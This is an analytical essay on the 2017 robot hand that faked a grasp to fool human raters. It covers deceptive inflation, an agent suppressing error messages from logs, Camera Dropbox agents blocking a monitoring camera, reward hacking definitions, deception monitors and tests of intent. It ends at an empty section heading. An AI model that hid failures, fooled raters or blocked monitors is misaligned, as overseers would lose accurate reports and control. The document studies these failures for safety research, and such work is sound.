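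Raters could go further and count a suspected fake as worse than an honest miss. Let v be the value they give the overlapping picture. Hovering earns v, trying to grasp earns 0.3v, and deliberately missing, by waving the hand visibly beside the ball, earns 0. Trying to grasp is never the unique best option, because hovering is best if v is positive, deliberately missing is best if v is negative, and all three tie if v is zero.

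Lang and colleagues prove the same thing with an abstract example with three actions. The first, which corresponds to hovering, always leads to a bad outcome that looks just like the good one. The second, trying, usually leads to the good outcome but sometimes to a visibly different one. The third, missing, always leads to that visibly different outcome. The proof assumes only that each comparison depends on the two pictures and that the two choice probabilities add up to 1, so it holds even if raters don't compute expected values. Changing how raters vote therefore can't fix the problem here as long as real and fake grasps look the same.

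It helps if real and fake grasps look different to raters. Suppose OpenAI's thick white lines worked well enough that raters gave a real grasp a 0.95 probability of being real and a fake one 0.05. Trying is then worth 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and hovering is worth 0.05, so trying now ranks higher.

The lines could be much less clear and still work. If raters give real grasps a probability of 0.95, trying to grasp earns more than hovering as long as they give the fake a probability below 0.285. But a weaker robot needs clearer pictures. One that succeeds in only 4% of its attempts would earn 0.038 for trying, less than the 0.05 for hovering, even with these lines. It might therefore help to start the robot on an easy object, as well as to improve the raters' view.

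### Hidden error messages

The main example in the paper is an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent first installs Nvidia drivers, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward, and a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5. The agent can also add a suffix to the command that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The rater dislikes a hidden failure at least as much as a visible one, so a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is zero or more.

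Let p_hide be the rater's belief that a silent log hides a failed installation. A visible failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4. The rater values a silent log at 1 − p_hide(5 + r), since it might also mean that the agent never tried. When the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the rater has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before training stops favouring the suffix. If r = 0, the rater has to be certain.

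Scepticism can work here, unlike in the grasping example, because a successful installation leaves its own message in the log, so the rater can penalise silence without penalising success. But scepticism can also penalise an honest agent. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. With r = 1, stopping has a true value of 1 but an observed value of 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging has a value of −2.5 by both measures, so training selects it. This is an example of overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to avoid being suspected of hiding a failure.

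A second example in the paper is closer to the fake grasp. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A verbose setting records success too, but the rater dislikes the long log. Stopping after Python corresponds to hovering, since it always produces a log that could mean success. Installing NumPy with default logging corresponds to trying to grasp, because it can fail visibly. Using the verbose setting is like lifting the ball clear of the table to prove the grasp, even though nobody wants it lifted.

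In this example a default installation is the best choice, yet standard training never selects it. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and verbose logging reduces the reward by 1. Training then selects stopping if the rater assigns a probability above 0.3 to a silent log meaning success, and verbose logging if that probability is below 0.3.

Lang and colleagues checked the algebra in small simulations, with the penalty set to 1 throughout. Their rater was a formula that gave the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct attempts. They fitted a reward to these probabilities and computed the best policy for it. They did this ten times per setting and got the same policy every time. They also tried a variant that was given the rater's belief and used it to interpret the choices.

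| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Best policy | Standard training | Training with known belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that silence hides a failure | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that silence hides a failure | Stop after drivers | Install, show errors | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that silence means success | Default logging | Stop after Python | Default logging |
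| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that silence means success | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

Standard training missed the best policy in all four settings. In the first, the policy that hides errors has a true value of 3.0 but an average observed value of 4.5, while the policy that shows errors is worth 3.5 on both counts. In the third, the agent that stopped after Python was overrated by 4.5 and received the same two labels as hovering. The researchers also varied the beliefs and penalties over a grid. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA task, and in all but four cases in the NumPy task. These results are good evidence that the algebra is right, but they involved no human raters, so they don't show how people form such beliefs.

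### Training with a known belief

The last column of the table raises the question of how much a training system could recover if it knew what raters believed. In the grasping example, let x be the unknown value of a real grasp and y the unknown value of a hover, with a visible miss fixed at 0. The feedback shows that the overlapping picture is worth 0.8. If the system knows that raters think the picture is a grasp with probability 0.8, it can write

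$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$$

The true answer, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfies this equation. So does x = 0 and y = 4, which would make hovering the only goal of the task. Raters with either set of values would make the same choices, so more comparisons of the same kind can't show which set is correct.

Theorem 5.2 gives the general form. Lang and colleagues collect the raters' beliefs in a matrix **B**, with a row for each observation and a column for each attempt, so that **B**G lists the value of every observation. They write **Γ** for the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each attempt. A return function G̃ then fits all the choices exactly when

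$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

where c is a constant. The kernel, ker **B**, contains the changes to the return that average out to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. The image, im **Γ**, contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The overlap between the two is what the paper calls the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, and a constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

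This explains the first row of the table. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log with or without the suffix that hides errors, so feedback determines only an average of the rewards for the two cases. Even a system that knows the rater's belief perfectly may assign a huge reward to success with the suffix, offset by a low reward for success without it, and then learn to hide errors. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although its two attempts with silent logs look identical, because the individual states also occur in other attempts that the rater can tell apart, and feedback on those attempts determines their rewards.

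For the robot hand, even poor reference lines would supply a second equation. Suppose raters believe that a real grasp is real with probability 0.6 and that a fake is real with probability 0.5. Standard training would still favour hovering, at 0.5 against 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A system that knew both beliefs could solve

$$0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$$

and find x = 1, y = 0. In principle, then, a slight difference in what raters believe is enough, given unlimited feedback.

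However, the solution is sensitive to errors in the assumed beliefs. If the system assumes the second belief is 0.55 instead of 0.5, it infers x = 1.4 and y = −0.6, which is inaccurate but still ranks grasping first. If it assumes 0.65, it infers x = −0.2 and y = 1.8, and trains the robot to hover. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief cause only limited errors in the inferred return. This limit is looser when the rater's beliefs about different pictures are more similar, and a misleading camera angle makes them very similar.

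Nobody could write down a rater's probabilities for every sequence of states in a realistic scene, and raters surely don't have such probabilities in mind. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. In their robot hand example, if a rater approves of a clip because they believe the hand is grasping the ball, the system should credit the approval to grasping, not to what the hand was actually doing.

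In the equation above, this means assuming that only holding matters, which sets y = 0 and leaves x = 1. The feedback now favours real grasps, even though raters still can't recognise them. But the system can apply what it has learned only if it can itself tell whether the hand is holding the ball. The ball's coordinates, which are available in a simulator, would help a lot, but a robot with one camera would have the same problem as the raters.

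The approach also has trouble with features that raters never notice. Lang and Forré describe a person who evaluates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The feedback then doesn't show how much the person dislikes vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards them fits the feedback as well as the true one does. Adding a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity, even though the person still misses the first one. The equivalent for the robot would be to include a few clips in which the fake is obvious, perhaps because they were filmed from the side. Raters' reactions to those clips would show how much they dislike a fake, and a system with an accurate model of their beliefs could apply this to the clips that fool them.

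Lang and Forré also show that the system doesn't need the exact belief model. It can use a broader one, as long as this can represent everything the true model can and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of large pretrained models, but report no experiments on this. The first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a broader model generally leaves more ambiguity.

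In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that manually specified belief models don't carry over to language-model agents working in open-ended text. They restate Lang and colleagues' result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error, J_obs − J, exceeds the best policy's by at least the true value lost. For the robot hand, the error is 0.80 for the worse policy and −0.06 for the best one, and the difference of 0.86 is larger than the 0.30 loss in true value.

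Their remedy is to train a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's actions and reports deception. A third model checks the reports and turns the confirmed ones into penalties. If the checker is perfect and the average penalty for every deceptive policy is larger than that policy's advantage in evaluation error (0.86 for hovering), the agent does best by being honest. In tests with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing search and shopping tasks without deception. But the monitor has access to information the evaluator lacks, so for the robot, this remedy is closer to adding a second camera than to interpreting the raters' votes more cleverly.

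### Raters who know the policy

So far the rater's belief has been fixed. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal rater who knows which policy produced each attempt, knows how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For this rater J_obs = J, so the problem disappears. If the robot always hovers, the rater gives the overlapping picture a probability of 0 of showing a grasp. If the robot tries to grasp, the rater gives the same picture a probability of 1, because a failed attempt would look different. J_obs is then 0 for the hovering policy and 0.3 for the grasping policy, and both values are correct. Such a rater could assess a policy without seeing any observations, by calculating its average return, which is one reason to regard the case as unrealistic.

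Actual raters may have a rough idea of what the robot tends to do. Suppose they think it hovers in a fraction h of its attempts and tries to grasp in the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an overlapping picture shows a real grasp is

$$\frac{0.3(1 - h)}{0.3(1 - h) + h}$$

A belief of 0.8 corresponds to h of about 7%. That value of h might be reasonable early in training, but it is far too low once the policy hovers most of the time. If raters learned that the robot hovered in half of its attempts, their belief would fall to 0.23.

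This correction is too weak to change the incentive. Even if raters know the mix exactly, they can't tell which kind of attempt a given clip shows, so hovering still earns 0.23 and trying earns only 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.07. As hovering becomes more common, both rewards shrink towards zero. The ideal rater succeeds by knowing the policy behind each clip, and nothing in the 2017 method gave raters this information.

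*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where people can know the AI's policy. An assistance game is a model in which a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows the details of what that is. In the paper's version, each may also see things that the other can't. If the human knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game, the human's beliefs can remain calibrated even if the assistant blocks some of what the human would otherwise see. Beliefs are calibrated when, for example, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The human becomes less certain but not systematically wrong, so the paper calls this "interference" rather than "deception".

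Under the formal definition, an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human strictly more information. Moving the hand in front of the ball doesn't quite fit, since the hand's position is part of the state and moving it elsewhere changes the world. The suffix that discards error messages fits better, at least when hiding a failure doesn't itself lower the reward.

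Emmons and colleagues find that even an assistant with the human's goals sometimes has reason to interfere with what the human sees. It may need to block one piece of information to signal a more important one. If the human acts only for immediate reward, the assistant may restrict what the human sees to learn the human's preferences, unless the human can tell it directly. If the human makes more mistakes when given complete information, the assistant may leave some out to make the decision easier. A blocked view is therefore not enough to show that a system's goals conflict with those of the people it works for. But none of these reasons seem to apply to the robot, because it was trained to win the raters' approval and the raters had nothing to gain from the missing depth information.

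Their paper also describes people who take observations at face value as observing naively. If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, such a person acts as though the temperature is 37 degrees, without considering whether someone has manipulated the reading. The 2017 instruction to judge only what the clip shows is very similar. It makes sense when what the raters see doesn't depend on what earns reward, but training a policy on their answers changes what they see.

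### How the other assumptions fit the robot

Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees the full state, but OpenAI doesn't report what the grasping policy received. The result doesn't rely heavily on this assumption, because two parts of the proof hold for any policy: the underlying identity and the argument that a policy that looks better but is worse must show one of the two failures. A policy that saw only the camera image could still learn to hover, since it would only have to line up the hand and the object in the picture.

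Deterministic observations are a reasonable assumption for a simulator, which normally draws the same picture from the same state. With a noisy camera, one attempt could produce several different clips, and the average choice rate would no longer translate exactly into a gap between average values, because the choice formula is nonlinear. The model also has only one rater. Raters with different beliefs about the same picture would cause a similar complication, but if most of them mistook the fake for a grasp, training would probably still favor the fake.

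A rater who spends a few seconds on a comparison is also unlikely to compute an expected return. The rater may just decide that the picture shows a grasp and treat that as certain. In the worked example, this raises the value of the picture from 0.8 to 1, which makes hovering look even better. Lang and colleagues describe their model of how people choose as optimistic, and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

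The theory fits the amount and kind of feedback less well. It assumes unlimited comparisons of whole attempts, while the 2017 robotics tasks used several hundred comparisons of short clips. Over a whole attempt, the raters' belief of 0.8 could drop for a hover and stay high for a real grasp, which would partly serve the same purpose as the white lines. With so few labels, the predictor may also have learned something other than G or G_obs.

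## Gaming, tricking or deceiving: which description fits

A hovering hand can count as deceptive inflation under Lang and colleagues' definition, whether or not the robot intended to mislead. Other writers have called the fake grasp gaming, hacking, tricking, fooling and deceiving. Some of these words imply much more about the robot than others, and the 2017 record doesn't support them all equally.

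### How the story changed in retelling

A year after OpenAI's post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) collected cases of AI systems that met a stated objective in a way their designers hadn't wanted. By 2020 the collection had about 60 entries. That year, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, explained the idea and used the robot hand to show how learning from human feedback can go wrong.

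Later papers cited the episode for different purposes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions it while developing a formal definition of reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses it in an argument about the risks of far more capable AI. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the weaknesses of human feedback, and *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a survey of systems that have learned to deceive.

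| Source | Wording | Credit for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "trick the evaluators" | Own work |
| Krakovna and colleagues | "learned to fool the human evaluator" | The 2017 paper |
| Skalse and colleagues | "tricks the reward model" | The 2017 blog post |
| Ngo and colleagues | "mistakenly received high reward" | The 2017 blog post |
| Casper and colleagues | "annotators were not able to tell the difference" | DeepMind's 2020 post |
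| Park and colleagues | "creating the illusion of grasping" | The 2017 paper |

Half of these credits are wrong or misleading. The grasping robot appears in OpenAI's blog post but not in the paper. Casper and colleagues write that Krakovna and colleagues trained the robot, but the DeepMind post only retells the story. A reader who follows their citation will reach that post, then the paper, and may never find the original paragraph. The citations also make the fake grasp look like a measured result from a published experiment.

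The ball in many retellings probably comes from the animation, since OpenAI's text doesn't mention one. The image description on DeepMind's copy describes a hand near a yellow sphere on a platform, with a red sphere floating above it. Neither post explains the red sphere. It may mark a target, in which case the robot was supposed to move the ball as well as hold it.

Park and colleagues add that the robot never touched the ball. OpenAI doesn't say this, and a hand resting against the ball without gripping it would also only appear to grasp it. Park and colleagues also write that the AI wasn't explicitly aware of the human evaluator. That is very likely true, but it is an inference from the training method.

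Skalse and colleagues describe the reward model, rather than the evaluators, as fooled. But if the evaluators mistook the fake for a real grasp, a reward model that scored it highly was correctly predicting their choices. The endless rallies in Pong are a better example of an error in the reward model itself.

The choice of words also affects the remedy. Casper and colleagues treat the episode as a case of partial observability, which they think can be addressed within RLHF. They list the problem that people can be misled separately and call it fundamental, meaning that solving it would require something other than RLHF. Park and colleagues, who treat the episode as deception, recommend regulating AI systems capable of deception and developing "AI lie detectors", which compare a system's output with its internal representation of the truth. A better view would have exposed the fake grasp,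 but a lie detector would have helped only if the policy represented whether the hand was holding the ball.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

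The fake grasp fits this definition less neatly, because there was no written reward to satisfy. If the specification was "grasp the object", as raters presumably wanted, hovering doesn't satisfy it even literally. Hovering satisfies the specification only if the specification was whatever the raters approved. Krakovna and colleagues would probably accept that reading, since they use "task specification" broadly, to include the reward, the training environment and other parts of development.

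A more recent definition avoids the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if a model's developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Hovering was clearly unintended. OpenAI published no scores, but training is unlikely to have produced a policy that hovers if hovering had scored badly.

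Neither definition requires the system to have a motive. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the misspecified task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that gaming is a good sign for someone who only wants to test the algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to earn reward.

Ngo and colleagues call the fake grasp reward hacking, which they define as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use this term only for behaviour during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation. The robot learned the fake grasp during training, so the term applies in both senses.

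Skalse and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing two reward functions, which in practice are a proxy and the true reward it stands in for. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two functions, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In the earlier worked example, let J₁ be the value that raters observe and J₂ the true value. Trying to grasp (π) has a J₁ of 0.24 and a J₂ of 0.30, while hovering (π′) has a J₁ of 0.80 and a J₂ of 0. Switching from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, so the raters' approval and the true reward are hackable. Unlike Lang and colleagues' theorem, this definition compares any two policies, so it also covers a robot that settles on hovering too early. Skalse and colleagues made it that general because training often settles on a policy that isn't the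 best even by the proxy.

However, almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a result worth less to the owner can never score higher, as long as the robot has a fixed list of rooms to clean.

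The reversal returns if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 a day and is worth 0.6 to the owner. One that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5 and is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If policies may act at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The 2017 robot hand is therefore a good example because training apparently found the reversal, not because its set-up was unusual in being hackable.

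### Reward tampering and a blocked camera

Reward tampering means corrupting the process that generates the reward, such as by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues also include influencing the people whose preferences define the task, as when a traffic system nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

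Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests tampering. The camera apparently recorded the scene correctly, and the raters still wanted to see a grasp. The hand changed what was in the clips, but so does every movement a robot makes. The reward predictor learned from the raters' choices about the misleading clips, which arguably corrupted it. But if that counted as tampering, so would every rater's mistake that rewards bad behaviour, and the term would no longer distinguish tampering from ordinary rater error.

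Camera Dropbox is a harder comparison, because its agent can block a camera. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases this small grid world on a 2015 proposal by Armstrong. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues after the first delivery, and the agent can deliver both boxes.

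Suppose the intended route takes n steps and the route that blocks the camera takes m steps. Blocking earns more in total when

$$2 - 0.01m > 1 - 0.01n, \quad \text{or} \quad m - n < 100$$

so a second delivery is worth almost 100 extra steps.

Blocking the camera brings a reward only later, so an agent will learn to do it only if training gives earlier moves credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of future steps that counted, which they call the optimisation horizon. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera.

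Their alternative, MONA, trains the agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what happens next. In Camera Dropbox, they calculated it from a policy that behaves as intended, and the agent learned to do the task without blocking the camera. When they added noise to the estimate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons still let it do so without blocking the camera.

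In both cases something comes between a camera and an object. The Camera Dropbox hack works because the camera misses an event, whereas the robot's fake grasp works because viewers misread a picture that still shows both the hand and the object. If the hand had covered the lens, raters would have seen that the view was gone. Camera Dropbox is also a case of tampering, because the agent disables the camera, which is part of the mechanism that ends the episode. As far as we know, the robot hand didn't disable anything.

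Training also doesn't need a long horizon to reinforce the fake grasp, because a hand in front of the ball looks successful in any clip that shows it there. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "single-step reward hacking" for an undesired action that earns high reward by itself, and say that MONA can't prevent it. They add that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make a rater think an action will turn out well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) similarly says that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble into a hack that earns reward immediately. MONA would therefore probably not have stopped the fake grasp. The hand needs many small movements to reach the line between camera and ball, but raters may reward those as progress too.

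The boundary between tampering and other reward hacking isn't sharp. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could prohibit tampering if the state captures the tampering's effects. In Camera Dropbox, a designer could deduct a point whenever a box stands in front of the camera. A similar penalty for the robot would require measuring the gap between the hand and the ball, and a team with that measurement would not have had to rely on what raters could see.

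### Deception without intent

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behaviour tends to create false beliefs and this results from optimisation for something other than accuracy.

The robot fits this definition fairly well. Hovering led raters to believe they were seeing a grasp, so they made favourable choices, which produced reward. The false belief was therefore a means to the reward. Training would not have reinforced an error that didn't affect the raters' choices, such as a mistake about the hand's weight. "Systematically" is the weakest part of the fit, because OpenAI gives one example and doesn't say how often the behaviour occurred.

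Park and colleagues also suggest asking whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. A person told to pick up a ball, who instead held a hand in front of it for the camera, would certainly seem deceptive, but we would be assuming they knew where the ball was. If they could see the scene only through the same flat picture, we might think they had misjudged the distance. The comparison therefore depends on what the robot knew, a question the definition was meant to avoid and one we can't answer from the 2017 record.

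A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on a clearer precedent, the signalling theory used to study animal deception. Biologists can call a signal deceptive because it benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, without making any claim about the sender's thoughts. Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, and birds that avoid wasps may avoid the flies too. The flies don't plan to mislead birds, but their ancestors survived more often when they looked more like wasps. Raters would have shaped the robot's policy similarly, by favouring movements that looked more like a grasp.

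The survey goes further, claiming that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when external conditions trigger it. The robot had the incentive and the fixed camera supplied the conditions, but faking the grasp took very little capability. A more capable robot might have had less reason to fake it.

### Deception with intent

A common philosophical definition is stricter: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli turned this into a formal definition for AI systems, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and test in two small games. An agent S deceives a target T about a claim φ if

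1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy over some alternative. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

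For example, in one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and a target that sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and gets only 1, while one that defends is taken for strong and gets 2. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, and under the definition it deceives the target about its strength.

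For the robot, let φ be the claim that the hand is holding the ball. Fooled raters believe φ, since they choose as they would if they had observed a grasp, and would choose differently if they had observed a miss. The robot probably doesn't believe φ, but not believing φ is a very easy condition to meet. A policy that hovers the same way whether or not the hand is holding anything doesn't believe φ in this sense, and neither does an object that can't act at all.

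Intention is the hard part to establish, because the answer depends on what "the agent" means. Suppose the raters were certain to approve of every clip, whatever the robot did. If "the agent" means the whole system, including the training process, it would then have no reason to hover rather than grasp, since both would be approved. By the test, the system hovers in order to get the raters' approval, so it intends their choices. If "the agent" means the finished network with its settings frozen, it would keep hovering even if approval were guaranteed or there were no raters, so by the same test it does not intend their choices.

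For Sahbane and colleagues, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the 2017 method, training does this adapting. Under the formal definition, the fake grasp may therefore count as deception by the robot and its training together, even if the network that moves the hand has no model of anyone it could deceive. Applying the definition to the robot is an extrapolation, because their examples are one-step games in which agents choose policies to maximise a known reward.

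People who say that the robot tricked its raters usually seem to mean the network. The best argument that the network meant to deceive is that the behaviour was so well suited to fooling a viewer. The hand ended up in one of the few places where a miss looks like a grasp, and when a person does something like this, we normally assume they had the viewer in mind.

Selection by reward also explains why the hand's position suited the camera's view, without assuming that the policy modeled the viewer. The method of Christiano and colleagues gives the policy no description of the raters or their beliefs. A policy that starts with random movements and keeps those that score well can end up placing the hand between the camera and the object without representing the camera. A network might still form such a representation, but it would gain little from one when the camera is fixed, and no published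 evidence shows that this policy did.

Ngo and colleagues present the robot as an example of ordinary reward hacking. They separately discuss situational awareness, the ability to choose actions using knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances, including how human supervisors will respond. A system with this ability could exploit mistakes in the reward only when it did not expect to be caught. As early evidence that language models have some of this knowledge, they report that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of test questions about things like its architecture and training. That model had learned from a great deal of text about people and AI, whereas the grasping robot, if it was trained like the others in the 2017 project, had learned only from simulated movement and reward.

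The distinction matters less for some remedies. Sahbane and colleagues tested a method that prevents deception by removing the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training. It made the signaller honest in the first game, but in the second the agent learned nothing because it could earn reward only by influencing the target. A robot that gets all its reward from raters would have the same problem. Another method, shielding, rejects any policy that a check finds deceptive. It worked in both games, but the check requires knowing whether φ is true, which for the robot means knowing whether the hand is holding the ball.

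### Tests that would bear on intent

Researchers with the simulator could have tested what the policy was responding to in several ways. The simplest is to freeze the trained policy and move the ball. In the earlier camera example, the ball was 0.20 m to the right and 2.0 m away, and the hand, 1.5 m away, lined up with it from 5 cm to its left. If the ball moves to 0.20 m on the left, the hand has to be 5 cm to its right to line up. A policy that had only learned to stop at a fixed offset from the ball would leave the hand 10 cm off the line, visibly to one side. A policy that kept the hand on the line would be following the line of sight or something equivalent.

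Moving the camera would be more informative. Put the camera half a metre to the right and leave the ball in its original place. A hand at the same depth must now be at

$$0.50 + (0.20 - 0.50) \times \frac{1.5}{2.0} = 0.275 \text{ m}$$

to line up with the ball, which is 12.5 cm to the right of its old position. If the frozen policy keeps the hand where it was, it has probably learned places in the room and not anything about the viewer. If the hand moves to the new line without further training, the policy is using information about the camera's view.

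How much a test that moves the camera can show depends on the policy's inputs. A policy that receives only the positions of the hand and the ball can't detect that the camera has moved, so its failure to follow wouldn't show much. A policy that receives the raters' camera image could follow by keeping the hand over the ball in the picture, without representing that a person will watch. The most telling result would be if a policy that receives the camera's position as a separate input still lined up the hand with the ball in the camera's view when the camera was somewhere it never was in training.

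Retraining with a second camera view for the raters would test whether their mistakes about depth sustained the fake grasp. If the fake disappeared, that would support this explanation. OpenAI's thick white lines were a rough version of this test. But the policy would change once hovering stopped earning reward, whether or not it intended to deceive, so the test can't establish intent.

Researchers could test whether the policy is sensitive to the raters by changing only what the raters can see. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use similar comparisons with language models. In one test, a customer service model has to share a link that lets customers rate it, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for an angry customer than for a satisfied one. For the robot, researchers could add a signal that shows the policy whether raters will see one view or two. If the policy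 grasped when they had two views and hovered when they had one, its behaviour would depend on what the raters could detect.

Even this could come from selection alone if training had included both situations. Park et al. and Ngo et al. both describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. A test was supposed to remove fast replicators, but the organisms evolved to slow down during the test and speed up again afterwards. They distinguished being tested from not being tested, but this doesn't require a concept of a tester. Stronger evidence of intent in the robot would be a policy that hid its failures from a new kind of observer in a way its training had never rewarded.

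## Scalable oversight: the argument the episode is used to support

The fake grasp can serve as a warning even if the robot had no intent to deceive. If raters reward what looks right, training may produce behaviour that only looks right, whatever the network represents internally. This is the main argument for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't reliably judge unaided.

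*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers, set out the problem a year before OpenAI's post. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers would like to reward the robot based on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. They have to use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper proposes combining a small number of careful evaluations with frequent quick ones.

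The main obstacle in this version of the problem is that a careful evaluation would give the right answer but takes too much time or money. Researchers now also use "scalable oversight" for work that experts might misjudge however long they took. The robot hand doesn't fit either version well. More time with the same flat clip wouldn't have shown the raters the depth, so they needed better evidence. But that evidence was easy to get, because a simulator stores the position of every object.

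### Four premises

The argument that people use the robot to support has four premises:

1. Training rewards the behaviour that raters judge to be good.
2. Raters make systematic mistakes about things they can't see or don't understand.
3. Training finds behaviour that exploits these mistakes when that is easier than doing the task.
4. More capable systems make the mistakes harder to notice.

If all four premises are true, ordinary human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems improve, and supervision has to improve with them. The fake grasp is one example of the first three: raters' choices determined the reward, a flat picture misled the raters, and hovering was easier than grasping. The episode provides no evidence for the fourth premise, about capability, because OpenAI described one robot at one level of skill.

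That premise matters most for predictions about future systems, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Suppose a system that tries to do the task succeeds with probability c, and raters approve every success and reject every failure. If the system fakes success instead, they approve with probability d. Training favours faking when d is greater than c. A more capable system is better at the task, which raises c, and probably better at faking, which raises d. The argument therefore holds only if d stays greater than c, as it would on tasks that remain very hard to do and easy to fake.

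### Raters with three minutes

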